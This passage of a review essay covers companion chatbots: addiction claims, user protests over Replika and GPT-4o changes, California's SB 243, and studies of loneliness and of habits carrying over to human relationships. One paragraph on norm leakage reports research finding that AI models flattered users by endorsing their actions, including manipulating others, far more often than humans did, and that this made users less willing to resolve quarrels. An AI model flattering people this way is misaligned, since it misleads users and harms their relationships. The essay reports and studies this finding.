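Dolan notes that the review's original search records did not survive and that its reconstructed set of studies is not exhaustive. It is therefore fair to call the claim unproven, but calling it disproved would go too far.

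People are addicted to a chatbot when they lose control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of their lives, or carry on despite real harm. Heavy use or missing the chatbot is not enough, but some users may well meet this standard. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a single mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. She is working with a therapist to reduce the time she spends with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

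Researchers at the University of British Columbia argue that chatbot addiction is real. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC, 2026) reports that they compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They chose posts by people who already called themselves addicted or feared they were, so the study can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

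*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the reactions to the loss of ERP to withdrawal, but says they may not be clinically diagnosable. I don't find the comparison very informative, because people grieving a spouse are also sad, angry and unable to think about anything else. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and compared the reactions to those after a breakup. They too say that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder.

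### What users said companies owed them

Protesters often said that a company had wronged them, which suggests they thought it had broken a norm. Lai studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. In about 27 percent of the posts, people expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and in 13 percent they said they depended on it for work.

Some users objected to the lack of notice. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business complained that it had gone "without prior notice", and another, whose companion was called Hugh, wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Others wanted continuity or a choice of models. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling this a basic right. Above all, they wanted the old version back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Semafor found users mourning it again in February 2026, although OpenAI said it had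 built the model's warmth into newer ones.

Lai found that people who complained of losing a choice used the language of rights and consent more often, in 28 percent of their posts compared with 15 percent of the rest. They were not clearly more likely to write about grief or betrayal. The first result is close to true by definition, since someone who says that a company "forced" a change on them is almost saying that they did not consent. The second is more informative because it suggests that the complaint about fairness was partly separate from the grief.

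Many of these demands are ordinary consumer complaints. Anyone who pays for software might expect a warning before a feature disappears, and the 321 posts about refunds suggest that many Replika users thought of themselves as customers. But the demand for a chance to say goodbye comes from human relationships, in which people blame a partner who leaves without a word. Luka also limited its remedy to people who had joined before the change, as if it owed something to existing couples but not to the public at large.

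The experiment about the companion with 600 other loves supports the same conclusion. Users were applying the norm of exclusivity, or something like it, to a chatbot, which is norm leakage in reverse, from people to AI. Neither the experiment nor the protests show that users had begun to expect anything different from other people.

Sexual refusal is the most worrying case. A human partner may say no at any time, without advance notice. After the update, Replika's chatbots answered sexual advances with lines like "Let's do something we're both comfortable with", which is how a considerate person might decline. Users felt rejected, and many demanded that Luka make the chatbots accept sexual advances again.

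Holdier and Weirich object to romantic chatbots because the chatbots can never reject the user, and they could take this as support. But many users blamed Luka for the refusals, not the companion. Butterworth was heartbroken because he thought Lily Rose knew she had changed. Someone who thinks this way may fully accept that a woman can turn him down. To find out, researchers would have to ask users how they judge a human partner's refusal, ideally both before and after they start using a companion.

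The option to revert reduced mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but it may also have a drawback. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to repair it. One kept loading old conversations into the chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Those who thought the loss was final tended to reflect on it and move on, although the researchers' summary table lists repeated repair attempts for them as well. A working restore button, like the one Luka provided, might keep users from getting stuck in this way, though a vague promise to listen to feedback probably would not.

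### Rules that users made for themselves

User communities also developed their own practices, mostly to look after members. Ingram reports in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that moderators of the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI put up an emergency post for distressed users after the launch of GPT-5. The moderators of the main Replika forums eventually stopped researchers from posting surveys because so many had arrived.

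Members share ways to keep a companion's behaviour the same. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes users writing standing instructions to preserve it through model updates. Some also treat the chatbot with courtesy. One user in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues moved a companion's personality to another service only "in agreement with this chatbot".

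Companion chatbots also led people to take on new duties to one another, most visibly on the forums. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe the grief as disenfranchised, meaning that other people don't recognise it as legitimate. Butterworth asked Tong how he could tell anyone around him that he was grieving. Online, he found a woman in California who had also lost her chatbot, and they began to text and roleplay together. Such users seem to expect each other to take a stranger's grief for a chatbot seriously. But support groups for other losses work in much the same way, so this may be an old norm applied to a new kind of loss.

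### Age limits and the law

Concern about children led to both the Italian order and Character.AI's largest change, a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. A fourteen-year-old boy had died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and the resulting lawsuit alleges that the platform encouraged emotional dependence without adequate safeguards. The company phased in the ban over about four weeks from October 2025, with a daily time limit in the meantime.

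Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". These users had some notice, which Replika's users never got, but they had no way to return to what they had before. The ban is still in place as of December 2026.

A company can hardly be obliged to keep running a companion that endangers a child, but it could still owe the child a decent ending. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that no major platform has designed one, and they propose companions with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start.

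Lawmakers have focused on safety and honesty. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed, it requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. Operators must start sending annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027.

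Other states are considering their own rules. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, covers emotional and relational harms and two chatbot bills from the last session.

SB 243 gives legal force to one norm of human relationships, that people should not deceive each other about who they are. It does not require companies to warn users before changing a companion, keep its behavior consistent, or let users return to the earlier version. Luka could again remove erotic roleplay from adults' Replikas without warning and still comply with the law.

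## Studies of loneliness and of how users treat other people

The people who mourned their Replikas on Reddit had chosen to use the app and to post about it. To find out how a companion chatbot affects people's lives, researchers have to randomly assign people to use one or follow the same people for months. Most studies of this kind measure loneliness. A few measure how people treat each other, but most of those don't include companion chatbots.

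### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days and sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. 155 people finished, 78 of them in the Replika group.

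The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (an 18-item scale that covers such things as satisfaction with one's friendships), or in how far they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. After a week, the Replika group reported wanting company more, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 for the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. However, the questions only asked whether participants wanted "someone to talk to", support or company, so some participants may have been thinking of Replika.

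A trial of this size would miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 of a standard deviation more than half the time, so it rules out a large change in loneliness but not a modest one. It also provides little evidence about devoted users, because most people told to use Replika evidently did not become attached to it. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people who answered from the Replika group had kept using it, while 40 of 65 had kept playing the word games.

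Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how human the chatbot seemed, for example whether it could feel love or was conscious. People with a stronger desire for company on the first day tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends (0.52), and usually thought the effect was good. The researchers conclude that seeing a chatbot as human is a key step in how using it affects a person's dealings with others.

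I think this conclusion is too strong. Nobody assigned participants to see Replika as human, and their scores on the social health scale did not vary with how human they found it. The "effect" is therefore what users believed had happened. Even among the word-game players, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported a larger effect on their relationships (0.33). Some people may give higher answers to both kinds of question.

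### Relief after a conversation, loneliness after a year

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. Over a week of use, the relief recurred each day but did not build up. De Freitas attributes it mainly to feeling heard.

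404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 300 first-semester students to message a fellow student every day, message a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those with a human partner and 2 percent among those with the chatbot, no more than among those who kept a journal. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped them. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that the chatbot group received support but had no chance to give it. The researchers add that the chatbot seemed to ease negative mood and that the trial does not show that it made anyone lonelier.

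The best-known evidence of harm over a longer period is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship.

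People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes at the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that the effect was small and about the same size in each direction. He would not call it a spiral, because other changes in someone's life could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

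The result also depends on how one measures loneliness. The isolation measure was a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable part of how people see themselves, which a chatbot is less likely to shift. That is possible, but if chatbots were replacing friendships on any scale, the broader measure would probably fall eventually. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

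A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely tonight and lonelier by next summer. The short experiments measure how people feel just after a conversation, while the surveys measure how isolated they have felt for months. Suppose a man who used to go to the pub on Fridays now spends those evenings with Replika. He may feel better every Friday and still find after a year that his friends have stopped inviting him. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but are a poor replacement for meals.

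A user can also feel close to a chatbot without becoming less lonely in general. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those closest to their AI got much more of a sense of care and belonging from it than the others did, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness.

### How much is due to lonely people choosing chatbots

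If lonely people are more likely to download a companion, its users will be lonelier than other people even if it has no effect on them. This is a serious problem for the most widely reported finding on Character.AI, which comes from *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues published the paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, after releasing it in 2025 as a preprint titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (a different study from the Elon survey of the same title). They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chats.

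Users who went to the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot about themselves. This surprised the researchers, since confiding in people usually improves well-being. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, they suspect this is partly because the chatbots cannot confide anything in return. But a woman whose marriage is collapsing has more to confide than a happily married one, and is also more miserable. A survey taken once cannot show whether confiding in the chatbot made her feel worse.

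In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the same group, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. This sample probably overlaps with the one in their earlier study, so the results do not independently confirm it. After the researchers accounted for users' well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end, those who had confided more at the start were not significantly worse off a year later.

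Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They take this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so losing touch with friends could just as easily have led people to use chatbots more. The effects were also small, and 63 percent of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Those who did return had been less happy and less intensive users at the start.

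In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with different voices, and on different topics. They detected no significant differences between these groups. People who chose to talk for longer tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was the cause.

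Researchers led by Yunhao Yuan at Aalto University compared Reddit posts by people who had started using AI companions such as Replika with posts by similar people who had not. The companion users began to write more about other people and express more emotion, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

Two further studies reached different results on chatbot use and loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, found that asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice were linked to greater loneliness, which was in turn linked to lower well-being.

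No study has measured how much of chatbot users' loneliness is due to lonely people being more likely to choose chatbots. I think this explains much of the gap between users and non-users in one-off surveys. It explains Folk and Dunn's result less well, because they tracked changes in the same people and asked about events such as breakups and moving house. A slowly fading friendship could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

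Some of the decline in human company also came before chatbots were common. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer reanalysed audio recordings from more than 2,000 people and estimated that the number of words a person spoke per day fell by 338 every year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28 percent.

### What happened when people gave up AI

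In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. This design avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The two-week group became less lonely than the other group by 0.10 of a standard deviation, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. They also met more people in person, without working any less. These effects are small, and people who know they are giving something up may look for benefits. Also, 14 percent of the two-week group missed the final survey of the experiment, compared with 26 percent of the other group.

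Most of these people used ChatGPT to get things done, and only about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone gave up a Replika they loved. But it suggests that AI can reduce contact between people even when nobody treats it as a friend, because some participants asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

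Small favours like these help people keep up friendships. If they became rarer, people might eventually see a request for one as an imposition. But Zhao and colleagues measured how often participants saw other people and how supported they felt, and did not ask whether anyone's views had changed about what friends should do for each other.

### Whether habits carry over to people

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the hypothesis of norm leakage in detail. Psychologists have known for decades that people apply human manners to computers. Gu and colleagues suggest that people now also carry habits from chatbots into their dealings with other people. Someone who gives a chatbot curt orders all day, and gets instant, cheerful compliance, may become curt with colleagues and resent it when they object.

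Two experiments by Tey and colleagues, with 1,261 participants in total, are regarded as among the clearest evidence on how using AI affects the way people treat others. All the participants worked with GPT-4, but some believed their partner was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding and less warm towards it. Afterwards, they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, whether their verdict was public or private.

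The effect was small, with the two groups' average ratings differing by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with an "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Working with an AI may have made people harsher, or believing that they were working with Alex may have made them kinder.

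Other experiments that Gu and colleagues review used games. In a study of 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger found that people who had played with uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. In another study, people were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer after an AI had treated them unfairly. Of the findings here, this one comes closest to a change in norms because it concerns blame.

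Flattery may matter more for friendship and love. Gu and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating someone. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and resolve it, yet they preferred that model.

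Nearly all the experiments on norm leakage used brief tasks or games, and none used an affectionate companion over months, which limits what they show about AI companions. Replika users don't usually order the chatbot around, and some feel they have to look after it, so the habit that carries over might be attentiveness. It might instead be an expectation that partners never argue. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may practise patience with AI, and that curtness may not spread to intimate relationships.

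They also expect more to carry over when an exchange seems more like human conversation, which would make companions riskier than task assistants. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Kim and McGill that offers some support. Participants watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects, and those who saw it dance were more willing afterwards to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. But watching a video of a robot is very different from using a companion for a year.

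A longitudinal study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues is titled *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026). That result comes closer to Turkle's prediction that people will judge each other by what chatbots can deliver, although people can find others tiring without blaming them for it.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help people meet their obligations. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated. The chatbot's agreeable manner did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it differed from the rehearsal. This suggests that users do not automatically hold people to a chatbot's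 standard, since the real conversation should then have disappointed them.

### What the public approves of

Pollsters such as Pew have mostly asked the public whether chatbots are harmful, not whether people act wrongly in using them. The question most relevant to norms is whether a romance with a chatbot counts as infidelity when the user has a human partner. Nobody appears to have asked comparable samples of the public this question in different years, so it is not known whether opinion has changed.

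Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether sex before marriage is wrong, so researchers can date the change in attitudes. A poll on AI romance now would at least provide a baseline. It would need to separate cases that people may judge differently, such as a wife who flirts with a character on Character.AI for fun, one who tells her husband about her Replika, and one who hides it.
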